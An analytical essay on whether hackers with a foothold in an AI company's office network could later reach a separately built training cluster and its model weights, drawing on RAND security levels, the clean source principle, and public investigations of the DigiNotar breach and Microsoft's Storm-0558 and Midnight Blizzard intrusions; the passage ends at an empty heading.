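# Whether intruders in an AI company's office network can reach a later, separately built training cluster

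## The claim, the reply and what each assumes

Training an AI model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. Foreign intelligence services have an obvious motive to do so, and several writers on AI security believe that state hackers are already inside the leading AI companies' ordinary networks, which include mail servers, staff laptops and shared drives. Today's models will probably lose most of their value within a few years, so the disagreement is over whether an intrusion today helps anyone steal later models.

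Suppose hackers working for a state got into an AI company's office network this year. They can read mail and run programs on some of the engineers' laptops, and nobody has noticed. In two years the company opens a new training cluster (a large set of AI chips wired together) in a different building, with its own network, and trains a model there that the hackers' government wants. One side says the cluster is already at risk, because hackers with two years inside the office network will find a way into it. The other side replies that the model's weights never have to be on the office network, so the company can isolate the cluster from it even if the hackers are still there.

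Which side is right affects how a company should spend its security budget. If intruders who enter the office network early can later reach the training cluster, the company should look for them now, before it has much worth stealing. Otherwise, it might do better to tolerate a poorly secured office network and spend the money on protecting the new cluster.

Published work on AI security contains pieces of both arguments, mostly in documents written for other purposes. The step-by-step versions below are reconstructions from those pieces.

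### Terms and security levels

A foothold is a lasting, unauthorised presence on at least one machine or account in an organisation. Intruders usually move from the first machine to others, which security specialists call lateral movement. For example, a password stolen from the first machine might give them access to a second, where an administrator has left credentials for a third.

Defenders answer with segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts and controlling the traffic between them. The cheapest form is a firewall rule that blocks certain traffic, but both parts may still share equipment, and anyone who can edit the rule can remove it. A jump host is a guarded machine that administrators must pass through, which gives defenders a single entry point to watch. Separate accounts make an office password useless in the protected part. Separate hardware means the two parts no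 longer share servers and switches, where a single flaw would expose both. An air gap goes furthest because it leaves no network connection between the protected network and outside ones, but people, storage media and equipment still pass in and out. An enclave is a separately protected network that holds an organisation's most valuable assets, with or without an air gap. A crossing is an intruder's passage from the ordinary network into the enclave.

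Most of the discussion measures protection on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker that a system at each level should keep out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reprints the matching attacker categories, with rough ceilings on the size of each operation.

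| Level | Attackers to keep out | Size of the operation | Access to the target at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million (insiders have far less) | None for outsiders; insiders have what their jobs give them |
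| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Not specified |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | "access developed over decades" |

In the last column, outsiders start with no access up to SL3, and only the top level gives the attacker long-standing access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, repeats the phrase in its threat model. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from the AI companies. Neither document specifies what the attacker has access to. OpenAI was founded only in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so decades of work must mostly have gone into other targets, such as telephone carriers and equipment suppliers. The phrase supports the idea that a top attacker begins with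 a head start, but it doesn't show that the attacker is already in any particular company's office network.

### Four premises

For a foothold in the office to cost the company its later weights, four things have to be true:

1. An intruder is in the company's network before the enclave exists.
2. The intruder survives there until the enclave is in use.
3. The enclave depends on something that the intruder controls.
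4. The intruder can use that dependency to take the weights or alter them.

The claim rests on four assumptions and fails if any one of them fails, so it is weaker than it sounds. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held (an invented figure), all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time. That calculation covers only one intruder using one route, though. A large company may have several intruders and dozens of routes, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is higher than the chance for any single attempt.

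The premise that intruders are present in the labs' office networks is plausible, and a careful company would plan as if it were true, but nobody has shown it in public for the labs as a group. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, judged all the leading American labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. They spoke to more than 100 specialists, but most of the sources for this judgement are anonymous and outsiders can't check them. The public cases they list include a phishing campaign against OpenAI staff and a Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms, but neither amounts to a lasting foothold on a network. "Penetrated" also covers recruited employees, who are a different problem because the company may well give them badges to the new building.

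The claim that intruders would stay in the office network until the cluster opens has less support than its frequent repetition suggests. RAND wrote that most advanced persistent threats, meaning state hackers and others who settle in for long stays, "persist for years before discovery". Its footnote cites a 2017 study of zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. How long a flaw stays secret doesn't show how long an intruder stays hidden, because a flaw can go unnoticed for years while defenders remove each intruder who used it within a month. The relevant measure is dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Even that is incomplete, because an intruder can lose access without being discovered when a company replaces laptops and passwords it doesn't know were compromised. However, the intruder may not need to last the full two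 years. Someone who slips a change into the cluster's software before it opens can lose access to the office network the week after and still have altered software inside the cluster.

Defenders of the reply reject the dependency premise. They say that a company building from scratch can arrange for the cluster to need nothing from the office. They can still grant that the hackers are in the office network and will stay there, and that a hacker with a foothold in the cluster would do great damage.

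An intruder who uses a dependency to steal the weights must first get at them and then get them out. The second step is harder than for most stolen data, because the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and RAND expects that size to make copying easier to notice or prevent. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws to Harris and Harris, one that could open access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee take weights off the servers undetected. OpenAI answered that the claims "appear outdated", according to Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Altering the weights needs no large transfer outward, so an intruder who can send data into the enclave but get nothing out could still do it. RAND's 2024 levels cover only theft, but Thiergart and colleagues also count tampering.

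### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that early intrusions "matter" can mean two things. The strong claim is that once hackers are in the office network, they will more or less inevitably steal the weights later. The weak claim is that getting into the office network makes the later attack easier. The hackers might learn who will administer the cluster, which firms will supply it, what software it will run and which employees have debts.

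The weak claim is almost certainly true, but how much a foothold helps is an open question. RAND observes that for states one more attack costs much less than the full cost of developing it, because they have already paid for tools and infrastructure that they can reuse. A foothold in the office network can be reused in the same way. If two years of reading the company's mail spare an attacker most of the reconnaissance, an operation with a hundred people might manage what would otherwise take a thousand. In RAND's terms, a cluster built to SL4 would then face attackers it can't stop, even though the cluster itself hadn't changed. No published estimate settles how much work a foothold saves, and the saving could as easily be trivial.

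One well-documented case in which intruders held the office for years and never reached the enclave is enough to refute the strong claim as a general rule. The same case does little to undermine the weak claim, since the intruders may have come closer, or spent less, than they would have from outside. The reply also has two versions. The stronger, that footholds in the office are irrelevant, contradicts the weak claim, but the weaker, that they need not lead to the weights, is compatible with it.

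### Network paths and dependencies

One system can affect another without a network path between them. A training cluster with no cable to the office can still be set up to trust things that come from the office. Much of the reply's appeal comes from picturing the missing cable, which leaves out this dependence.

An intruder in the office network may be able to reach the new cluster even if no cable joins the two networks. When an engineer logs in to the cluster, an identity system (the service that decides who a user or machine is and what each may do) has to recognise her. If the cluster takes its list of users from the office directory, even by a weekly copy on a disk, whoever controls the directory can add an administrator. The engineer then installs a new version of the training software. Her colleagues wrote it on office laptops, an office server assembled it, and another office machine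 attached the digital signature that the cluster checks before accepting it. If an intruder changed the code before it was signed, it will still pass that check. Later, a technician arrives to fix a fault and plugs in a laptop that he used for email that morning.

Two networks can also be physically linked without giving an intruder in one control over the other. A cluster might send its activity logs to the office through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. An intruder who controls every machine in the office can read the logs, which is a leak, but he cannot send instructions back through the diode and controls nothing inside the cluster. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) includes such devices in its proposed design.

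Microsoft's guidance on protecting administrators' accounts has a rule for this, called the clean source principle. Anything that controls a system is a security dependency of that system and has to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. The same rule applies to whatever controls the dependency, and so on. If an administrator's account controls the cluster, a laptop controls the account (because the administrator types her password on it), and an update server controls the laptop, then the update server controls the cluster. A system therefore can't be more secure than the least secure thing in the chain that controls it.

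An assessor can test the dependency premise by listing everything that controls the cluster, then everything that controls those things, until the list stops growing. If the list includes a machine or account in the office, an intruder who takes it over has a way to act on the cluster, even if no cable connects the office to the cluster. If it doesn't, the reply is right about this cluster, at least as far as control goes. The list is hard to draw up in practice because companies tend to forget old arrangements and emergency accounts.

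Some dangerous dependencies have nothing to do with the office network. Harris and Harris describe the baseboard management controller, a small chip on a server's main board that keeps running when the server is off and can read the firmware, the low-level code that starts the machine. One Taiwanese firm, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of them. A state that tampered with those chips before delivery would be inside the enclave on its first day without having entered the company's network. This is a serious threat to any cluster, but it doesn't support the claim about footholds, because a company with no intruders in its office network would be just as exposed. An office foothold would help such an attacker only slightly, for instance by showing which supplier has the order and when the shipment leaves.

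The reply also assumes that the weights exist only in the enclave. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common. An intruder who finds a copy there can steal the weights without entering the enclave.

### Positions in print

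In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for locking down the labs early. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that the labs are "fully penetrated", but his own reasons for haste are different. Secure hardware and cluster designs take years to develop, and the algorithmic secrets, the techniques for building better models, are already leaking. He wrote that securing the weights themselves "doesn't matter that much right now". Someone could accept all of this and still think that the intruders of 2024 will be irrelevant to the weights of 2028. His remedy includes data centres with full air gaps, so he evidently thinks a new facility can be made much safer than the old network, though only with a government's help. He reports one expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China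 could probably still take the weights if it made them its first priority.

Although Harris and Harris are sure that the labs are compromised, they come closest to the reply. They say that a national project to build superintelligence "needs a new data center build", with security designed in from the start. They don't think the building is sufficient and would also vet the people who move into it. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of the sites companies are putting up now could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted" to the necessary level. In their report, the two are less absolute and expect urgent retrofits if the government recognises the need late. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, takes a milder version of the same view in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which says that including security features at the outset is simpler, cheaper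 and sometimes necessary.

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, wants the American government to pay for purpose-built facilities. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he proposes starting with a study of what such a site would require, including whether any existing one could be converted. Small prototypes would follow, able to run models but not to train them from scratch, and then full-scale government-owned centres costing tens of billions of dollars. He suggests that the prototypes could also serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to need this much protection. But the move would protect a model's weights only from the day they arrived, and an intruder may already have copied them from the ordinary cluster where the model was trained. RAND's 2026 design has the same limitation. Its authors say engineers could build it today with proven technologies,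 but it covers only inference, the running of finished models.

Thiergart and colleagues avoid the gap by putting training inside the isolated network too. They want companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. For that to be possible, slow parts such as construction and hardware orders must begin years earlier, because they think nobody can retrofit these at short notice. Their target is 2028 or 2029, so the company in the example would be planning its enclave now. Unless it takes unusual care, it will do so by email on the office network, where the intruder can see the floor plans, the supplier contracts and the names of the first administrators.

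## DigiNotar in 2011, from a public web server to the certificate-signing network

In June 2011, an intruder broke into the public website of DigiNotar, a Dutch company founded in 1998, and got from there into its enclave in about two weeks. The case tests the dependency premise because the intruder made that crossing and investigators later reconstructed most of the path. The enclave already existed at the time of the break-in, so the case can't show whether an intruder would keep access for years until an enclave opens.

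DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Anyone who could make its signing servers sign a certificate could pose as almost any website without causing a browser warning. DigiNotar's business depended on preventing this, because browser makers can remove an authority from the list their browsers accept.

Most of the public evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. Its chief executive reported interim findings within a week in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011). The final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), took another year and is based on disk images of 265 machines and about 113 million firewall log entries.

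### The enclave as designed

DigiNotar divided its network into 24 segments, with a firewall controlling the traffic between them. The public web servers were in an outer zone, most ordinary machines in an office network, and the administrators' workstations in a management network. The best-protected segment, Secure-net, held eight signing servers and a hardware security module, a device that stores the secret signing keys and prevents them from leaving unencrypted. Entering the room with these machines required a card for its interlocking doors, a hand scan and a PIN. No machine on the Internet could connect to Secure-net directly.

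The company still had to get orders into Secure-net and certificates out. Customers ordered on the public website, which passed each order to a server in an intermediate zone. A program in Secure-net collected the orders from there at intervals, so nobody outside had to open a connection into Secure-net. But the staff who processed orders used workstations that could reach both the signing servers and the customer records in the office network. An application server in Secure-net sent scheduled email through the office mail server. Administrators managed every system, including the signing servers, by remote desktop, which lets a user view and control one computer from another. By 2011 the firewall had 156 rules, many of them exceptions for traffic between network segments.

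### From the website to the signing servers

On 17 June 2011 the intruder broke into two public web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws. He left scripts there for moving files in and out, and from then on used the servers as a relay between the Internet and machines deeper in the network.

Before noon that day, one of the web servers was opening connections to a database server in the office network, and the firewall accepted them. The web server hadn't used that path in the previous 16 days. A settings file on the web server contained the database password, which was the user name followed by "12345!". Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had used a password he found, but they didn't settle whether he found it in that file. By the evening he was active on the database server.

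Over the next two weeks he gathered passwords in the office network, and on 29 June he began to probe the other segments. To get a remote desktop session past the firewall, he installed a program on the database server that opened an outgoing connection to one of the public web servers. The firewall allowed the connection because it used the port that normally carries encrypted web pages, and he ran his session back through it.

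The earliest trace in Secure-net dates from 1:16 a.m. on 1 July, when a workstation there began scanning other machines on its network segment. The firewall didn't record traffic within a segment, and the scan appears in its logs only because it also hit the firewall's own address. Fox-IT presumed that the intruder had entered Secure-net through this workstation, which belonged to a system for the Dutch tax administration. The investigators never examined the workstation, and the final report does not establish how he got into Secure-net.

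Just after midnight on 2 July, a signing server connected to the relay. Before 2 a.m., the intruder was using administrator rights on another signing server, which issued certificates for the Dutch government. He then spent a week learning to use the signing software, with many failed attempts. On 10 July, 23 days after the first break-in, he obtained his first forged certificate, which covered every Google website.

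### The certificates and their victims

The logs show 531 forged certificates: 283 on 10 July, 124 on 18 July and 124 on 20 July. They carried names including Google, Skype, Facebook, Microsoft's update service, the CIA and Mossad. Prins had reported the same total and saw no sign of others, but the final report instead called the total unverifiable. The signing servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder could edit them, and investigators found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. The interim report had also cited the government server's logs as some reassurance because they passed an integrity check. But Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that someone, presumably the intruder, had switched off that server's logging for about eight hours on 2 July.

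DigiNotar noticed the forgeries on 19 July, after repairing a routine check that compared issued certificates with the office records. It revoked the ones it could find and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for Google's sites, whose serial number survived only in a deleted database file.

From 4 August somebody used that certificate on a large scale against people in Iran, sending users who tried to reach Google to an impostor site that their browsers accepted as genuine. Its operator could read their email and steal their passwords. The attack continued until 29 August, the day after a Gmail user posted a warning that Google's Chrome browser had displayed. Chrome ran an extra check on Google's own certificates.

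Browsers commonly check with the issuer that a certificate is still valid, so DigiNotar's logs could be used to estimate the number of victims. Its server had returned "good" for the Google certificate to requests from 298,140 Internet addresses. The number of people is less certain, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never check. Prins put more than 99 per cent of the addresses in Iran. The final report lowered this to 95 per cent but found that the rest were mainly proxies and similar relays, so nearly all the victims were probably in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and a Dutch court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

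### Who was behind it

The intruder left a Farsi phrase in a script on one signing server. The same phrase had turned up after a break-in at another certificate authority, Comodo, in March 2011, and an anonymous hacker claimed both attacks. According to SecurityWeek, he said he chose DigiNotar to punish the Dutch government for its part in the deaths of 8,000 Muslims, an apparent reference to the Srebrenica massacre of 1995. The intruder usually connected through proxies, but on 24 July he forgot to, which exposed the address of an Iranian broadband connection for five seconds. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the evidence pointed to someone in Iran. They didn't say whether one person or several had done it, and they didn't attribute the intrusion to the Iranian government. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*,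 a link to the government was press speculation at the time.

The case for state involvement rests on who the victims were. Iran's security services would have wanted to read the email of hundreds of thousands of Iranians, while a lone hacker would have had little use for it. The number of users diverted is weaker evidence of a government's role than it first appears. Fox-IT found that the pattern of requests best fitted a technique that sends a flood of forged replies to the servers that translate website names into network addresses. This technique doesn't require control of a country's Internet equipment. Two methods that would have needed privileged access to such equipment fitted the pattern less well. Fox-IT said it couldn't settle the matter without knowing more about Iran's networks.

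A state probably benefited from the intrusion, but nobody has shown that a state carried it out. The hacker may have worked for the government, sold or given it the certificates, or had nothing to do with it. DigiNotar is therefore only a weak example of a state attack. It is still useful evidence on whether an office foothold can lead into an enclave, because a state could have done what a weaker attacker did. If the hacker worked alone, his several weeks of work were an operation of about the size that RAND's SL2 is meant to stop. His success is much weaker evidence of how states would fare against an enclave built to SL4 or SL5.

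There is also no good evidence that the intruder had been waiting inside for years. Prins mentioned a possible earlier breach of the website in May 2009, which his team hadn't yet looked into in detail, but the final report dates the first entry to 17 June 2011. DigiNotar noticed the forgeries 32 days later, on 19 July.

### Why the separation failed

In the interim report, written before his team had analysed the firewall logs, Prins said that the separation of critical components "was not functioning or was not in place". The final report found that the layout of the zones followed best practice, but that DigiNotar didn't strictly define or enforce them. Fox-IT based its description of the firewall on interviews with the administrators and never checked the exact rules, but the logs record what happened to particular connections.

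| From | To | Date (2011) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web server | Office database server, database port | 17 June | Accepted |
| Office database server | Application server in Secure-net, remote desktop | 30 June | Failed |
| Office database server | Application server in Secure-net, web ports | 30 June | Accepted |
| Signing servers | DigiNotar's own public web server, web port | From 2 July | Accepted |
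| Signing server | Intruder's address on the Internet | 4 July | Blocked |

The accepted web connection on 30 June occurred about 23 hours before the first trace of the intruder in Secure-net. It may have been how he got in, but Fox-IT couldn't establish with certainty that the connection was his.

The last two rows show how he got his certificates out. When he tried to connect a signing server straight to the Internet, the firewall blocked the connection. But it allowed signing servers to connect to the company's web server, which he had controlled for two weeks. From 4 July, one of them contacted that web server at fixed times every day, apparently to transfer files automatically. This was enough for certificates, which are only a few kilobytes each. The weights of a leading model are roughly a billion times larger, so DigiNotar is poor evidence that anyone could get them out the same way.

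Exceptions in the firewall let the intruder reach the signing servers, but he still needed an account that could log in to them. The servers all belonged to a single Windows domain, a group of machines that share one identity system, so a domain administrator could log in to any of them. Prins reported that a single user name and password gave access to them all, and that the password was weak enough to guess by brute force. On a public web server, Hoogstraaten and colleagues found a file containing a scrambled copy of an administrator's password, from which the password was easy to recover. They don't establish that it was the same password that gave access to the signing servers. If it was, the intruder could have obtained it before entering the signing network.

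The intruder could forge certificates without removing the signing keys from the hardware security module, because the module would sign whatever the signing software sent it while a key was active. An employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN to activate a key, but the servers regularly signed lists of revoked certificates with nobody present, so the keys must already have been active. DigiNotar couldn't produce records of when its staff had inserted or removed most of the cards. Its procedures also required two people to approve an order, but they did so in a separate application, before the order reached the signing software. The intruder bypassed this check by working directly in the signing software.

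One set of keys was probably never misused. The intruder had taken over the server that issued certificates for electronic card payments and installed a password-cracking tool on it, but according to DigiNotar, the smartcard for those keys was in a vault throughout the intrusion. This was the only certificate authority that Fox-IT could rule out as a source of forgeries, and it was protected because nobody could insert the card over the network.

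Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommended air-gapping vital systems as far as possible. An air gap around Secure-net would have closed every path into or out of it listed in the table, but staff would have had to carry orders in and certificates out by hand, and administrators would have had to work inside the room. DigiNotar chose remote administration because it was more convenient. The hand scanner restricted physical access to the signing servers, but administrators logged in to them over the network from another room. Under the clean source principle, Secure-net was only as secure as the administrators' workstations and the accounts used on them. Although Secure-net was a separate network zone, anyone with an administrator's password and a way through the firewall could control it from a compromised machine outside.

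## Microsoft from 2021 to 2024, a signing key and a test account

DigiNotar's intruder had to work inside the signing network to forge certificates, because the hardware module there never released its keys. The group that broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 had a copy of one of the company's signing keys and could use it from anywhere. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and American investigators tie it to the Chinese government. Later that year another group, Midnight Blizzard, started from an old test account and got into the mailboxes of Microsoft's senior leaders. The American and British governments identify Midnight Blizzard as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Both groups exploited Microsoft's identity systems. States were probably behind both, so these cases are better evidence than DigiNotar of what a state can do.

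The main source on Storm-0558 is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and private-sector specialists that the US government set up to examine major security incidents. It took evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft. It didn't investigate Midnight Blizzard, so the evidence on that group comes mostly from Microsoft's own posts and regulatory filings.

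### What the key opened

Storm-0558 signed its own login tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016, and Microsoft's email service accepted them as proof that an account's owner had logged in. The group needed neither the owner's password nor access to the owner's computer.

The key belonged to the identity system for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Microsoft ran a separate system, with separate keys, for companies and governments, so the stolen key shouldn't have opened their mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In September 2018, the company set up a single place to publish the data for checking both systems' signatures, because customers wanted applications that worked with both. Its mail developers switched to the shared data in 2022. They assumed a standard code library would check which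 kind of account each key was valid for, but it didn't. After the switch, the mail service accepted the consumer key for corporate and government mailboxes.

The key and this flaw together gave Storm-0558 "full access to essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world", according to the Board. Exchange Online is Microsoft's hosted email service. The key would also have worked on other applications that trusted the same signature, including some run by other companies. Microsoft is confident that the group used the key only for mail.

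The group read far less than the key allowed. In May and June 2023 it entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments, four foreign government bodies and three think tanks. It also entered 503 personal accounts linked to those organisations, at least 391 of them in the United States. The individual victims included Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, then ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

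The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. It could see the activity because it had paid for extra logs and written its own alerts to search them. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and did not realize until 26 June that someone was signing tokens with its key. Almost as soon as Microsoft blocked the key, it saw the group phishing for access to the same mailboxes, which suggests that the group had no other way into them.

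### How the key got out

Microsoft kept the key in what it called "a highly isolated and restricted production environment". Employees there had to pass background checks and use dedicated accounts, secured workstations and hardware login devices. They received only the access they needed for a task, and only for as long as they needed it. They couldn't read email, join video calls or browse the web from inside the environment. The corporate network allowed all of these, so company policy was that keys should never leave the isolated environment. These rules were much stricter than DigiNotar's, although Microsoft's post describes the controls on staff in more detail than the network boundary.

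Microsoft found no sign that Storm-0558 had broken into the identity system, and in September 2023 it offered an explanation that didn't require such a break-in. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that engineers use to find the cause of a failure. The software should have removed the signing key from the dump but didn't. Staff then moved the dump to a debugging environment on the Internet-connected corporate network, and automatic scans for leaked secrets missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but called this "the most probable mechanism".

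On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction to the same post that withdrew the central fact.

| Question | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the key in a crash dump? | Yes, because of a timing error in the software | Microsoft has found no dump that contains it |
| What did the timing error do? | It left the key in the dump | It affected whether the dump could leave the isolated environment |
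| Could staff move dumps out? | Yes, this was consistent with standard practice | Nothing prohibited it at the time; the rules now do |
| How did the group get the key? | Most probably from the dump, through the engineer's account | The leading hypothesis is that key material left through "operational errors" and the group reached it through an engineer's account |

Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised the post was inaccurate soon after publishing it. It corrected the post four months later, after repeated questions from the Board, having earlier described the errors as "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause couldn't judge their own risk. It found that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key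 when it was created and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and was still working through them nine months after the discovery. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, judged that the crash-dump account had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible".

Microsoft's revised hypothesis is broader than the original, since "operational errors" could cover any mistake that let the key out. It has little direct support, because the company had found no evidence of anyone moving the key improperly. Microsoft considers an insider unlikely, but nobody has ruled one out. The case therefore proves that a key from an isolated environment reached a group working for a foreign state, but not that the key passed through the office network.

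According to Microsoft's correction, nothing in 2021 prohibited staff from taking crash dumps out of the signing environment, and the scans meant to catch stray secrets had gaps. Crash dumps could therefore have carried secrets from the isolated environment to the office network, whether or not Storm-0558's key left that way.

### The engineer from Affirmed Networks

The engineer whose account Storm-0558 took over joined Microsoft when it bought Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G and other networking technology, in April 2020. Microsoft told the Board that it believes the group had already compromised the engineer's device before the purchase, targeting the engineer for expertise in that field. Microsoft then issued corporate credentials that worked on the compromised device. The group captured a login token, reused it to enter the corporate network as the engineer, and had access between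 April and August 2021.

If Microsoft is right about the order of events, the group's foothold on that device lasted about a year before it led into Microsoft's network. This gives some support to the premise that intruders can keep their access until a valuable target appears, though it rests on Microsoft's belief, not published evidence. It would also mean that an intruder can get into a company by breaking into another company that it later buys.

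The Board reported that Microsoft has no direct evidence linking the 2021 intrusion to the theft of the key. Microsoft thinks the intrusion probably led to the theft because it knows of no other time that Storm-0558 was in its network. That reason is weak, because Microsoft could have missed another intrusion, just as it missed the theft of the key.

The evidence of what the group wanted from the corporate network is better. Microsoft found that in 2021 the group had searched internal documents for material on identity systems and on the management of Azure, the company's cloud platform. Google has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. That group had tried to find out where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers wrote it and how the companies stored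 their keys. This fits the weak claim that footholds make a later attack easier.

If Storm-0558 did steal the key in 2021, the key opened only consumer services at the time, as far as is known. The mail developers' change the following year made that key valid for government mail. The group would then have gained access to a protected system that did not accept the key at the time of the theft, without having to stay in Microsoft's network. A new training cluster that accepted logins signed with a company's existing keys would have the same weakness from the day it opened.

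Microsoft could have prevented this by replacing the key on schedule. It had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed the work. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about the key's age. The Board concluded that regular replacement would have made the key invalid by 2023, regardless of how the group had obtained it.

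### From a test account to corporate mail

Microsoft discovered Midnight Blizzard's intrusion on 12 January 2024. A week later, Microsoft (2024) announced that the group had got in during late November 2023 and had taken emails and attached documents from "a very small percentage" of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The group first looked for what Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), filed with the American financial regulator, reports that the company removed the group from the email accounts on about 13 January, some seven weeks after it got in.

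Microsoft described the path in a technical post later that month. The group tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid locking them. It sent the attempts through home Internet connections to make them look ordinary. One password opened an old account in a test tenant. A tenant is an organisation's compartment in Microsoft's cloud, with its own users and permissions. The account required only a password to log in.

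The test tenant contained an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment, although a test tenant should hold nothing of value and offer no way into the corporate one. Applications in Microsoft's cloud can have their own permissions, separate from those of the people who use them. The group created new applications, made a user account to approve them, and used the old test application to give the new applications a permission that allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online. Microsoft's posts don't explain why a test application had this access. Most likely, someone granted it for convenience and nobody removed it afterwards.

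Removing the group from the mailboxes did not end the intrusion. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that Midnight Blizzard was using information from the stolen mail to get into other systems, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. The mail contained various kinds of secrets, including some that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. In February, the group increased some parts of its attack, such as password guessing, by as much as tenfold over January. In an amended filing the same day as the report, Microsoft (2024) described the attack as ongoing, warned that "further unauthorized access may occur", and reported no material effect on its operations.

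Other organisations were exposed too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive, *ED 24-02*, in April 2024 because the stolen mail included correspondence between federal agencies and Microsoft.

In January, Microsoft said there was no evidence that the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. In March, it said only that it had found no evidence of a compromise of the customer-facing systems it hosts. The March post didn't repeat the assurance about AI systems, but that isn't a sign that the group reached them. The later news that the group had reached source code doesn't show that the January statement was wrong when Microsoft made it, since the group may have reached the code afterwards. On the public record, Midnight Blizzard got from a test tenant into the corporate one and then into some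 internal systems, but not into the services Microsoft runs for its customers. This partly supports the reply that an enclave can survive a compromised office, although it rests on Microsoft's own statements, made while the attack was still going on.

### Leaked secrets and leftover permissions

A firewall that blocks every incoming connection doesn't stop employees from carrying files out for a good reason. If a crash dump or an email contains a secret that the protected side still accepts, an intruder in the office network can take it without attacking the boundary. He keeps his copy even after he is evicted. Midnight Blizzard was still exploiting stolen mail weeks after it lost access to the mailboxes. With a stolen secret, as with tampered software, an intruder therefore doesn't need to remain in the office network until the enclave opens. The company has to replace the secret, which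 it can't do if it doesn't know that anyone has it.

However, a stolen secret is useful only if the thief can connect to a system that accepts it. Anyone on the Internet can connect to Exchange Online, so Storm-0558 could present its forged tokens from rented servers. If a training cluster accepted no outside connections, a thief with a valid key couldn't use it without also controlling a machine that could reach the cluster, such as an engineer's laptop. The two Microsoft cases are therefore stronger evidence about cloud services that anyone can contact than about clusters that few people can reach. A signing key is also small enough to sit unnoticed in a crash dump. A leading model's weights are almost certainly too large for that, but a training cluster might accidentally leak a credential that gives access to them.

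Leftover permissions are harder to find than open network paths. The test tenant and the corporate tenant had separate users, and a network diagram would have shown nothing wrong. An entry in one application's list of permissions connected them. Under the clean source principle, that application and the test account that led to it should both have been listed among the things that controlled Microsoft's corporate mail. A company that builds a new cluster with its own identity system starts without such leftovers, but it keeps that advantage only if it resists granting exceptions once the cluster is in use.

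A company can also limit how much access a single stolen secret gives. Microsoft had one key that could sign tokens for every consumer account and, because of the flaw, for corporate accounts too. The Board found that other large cloud companies had redesigned their identity systems after Operation Aurora. Google records most of the credentials it issues in a database, so it can reject one it never issued. Amazon gives each customer separate keys and signs each request in a way that authorises only that action. The Board judged that each of these measures would have helped prevent, limit or detect what Storm-0558 did.

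### Microsoft's changes since

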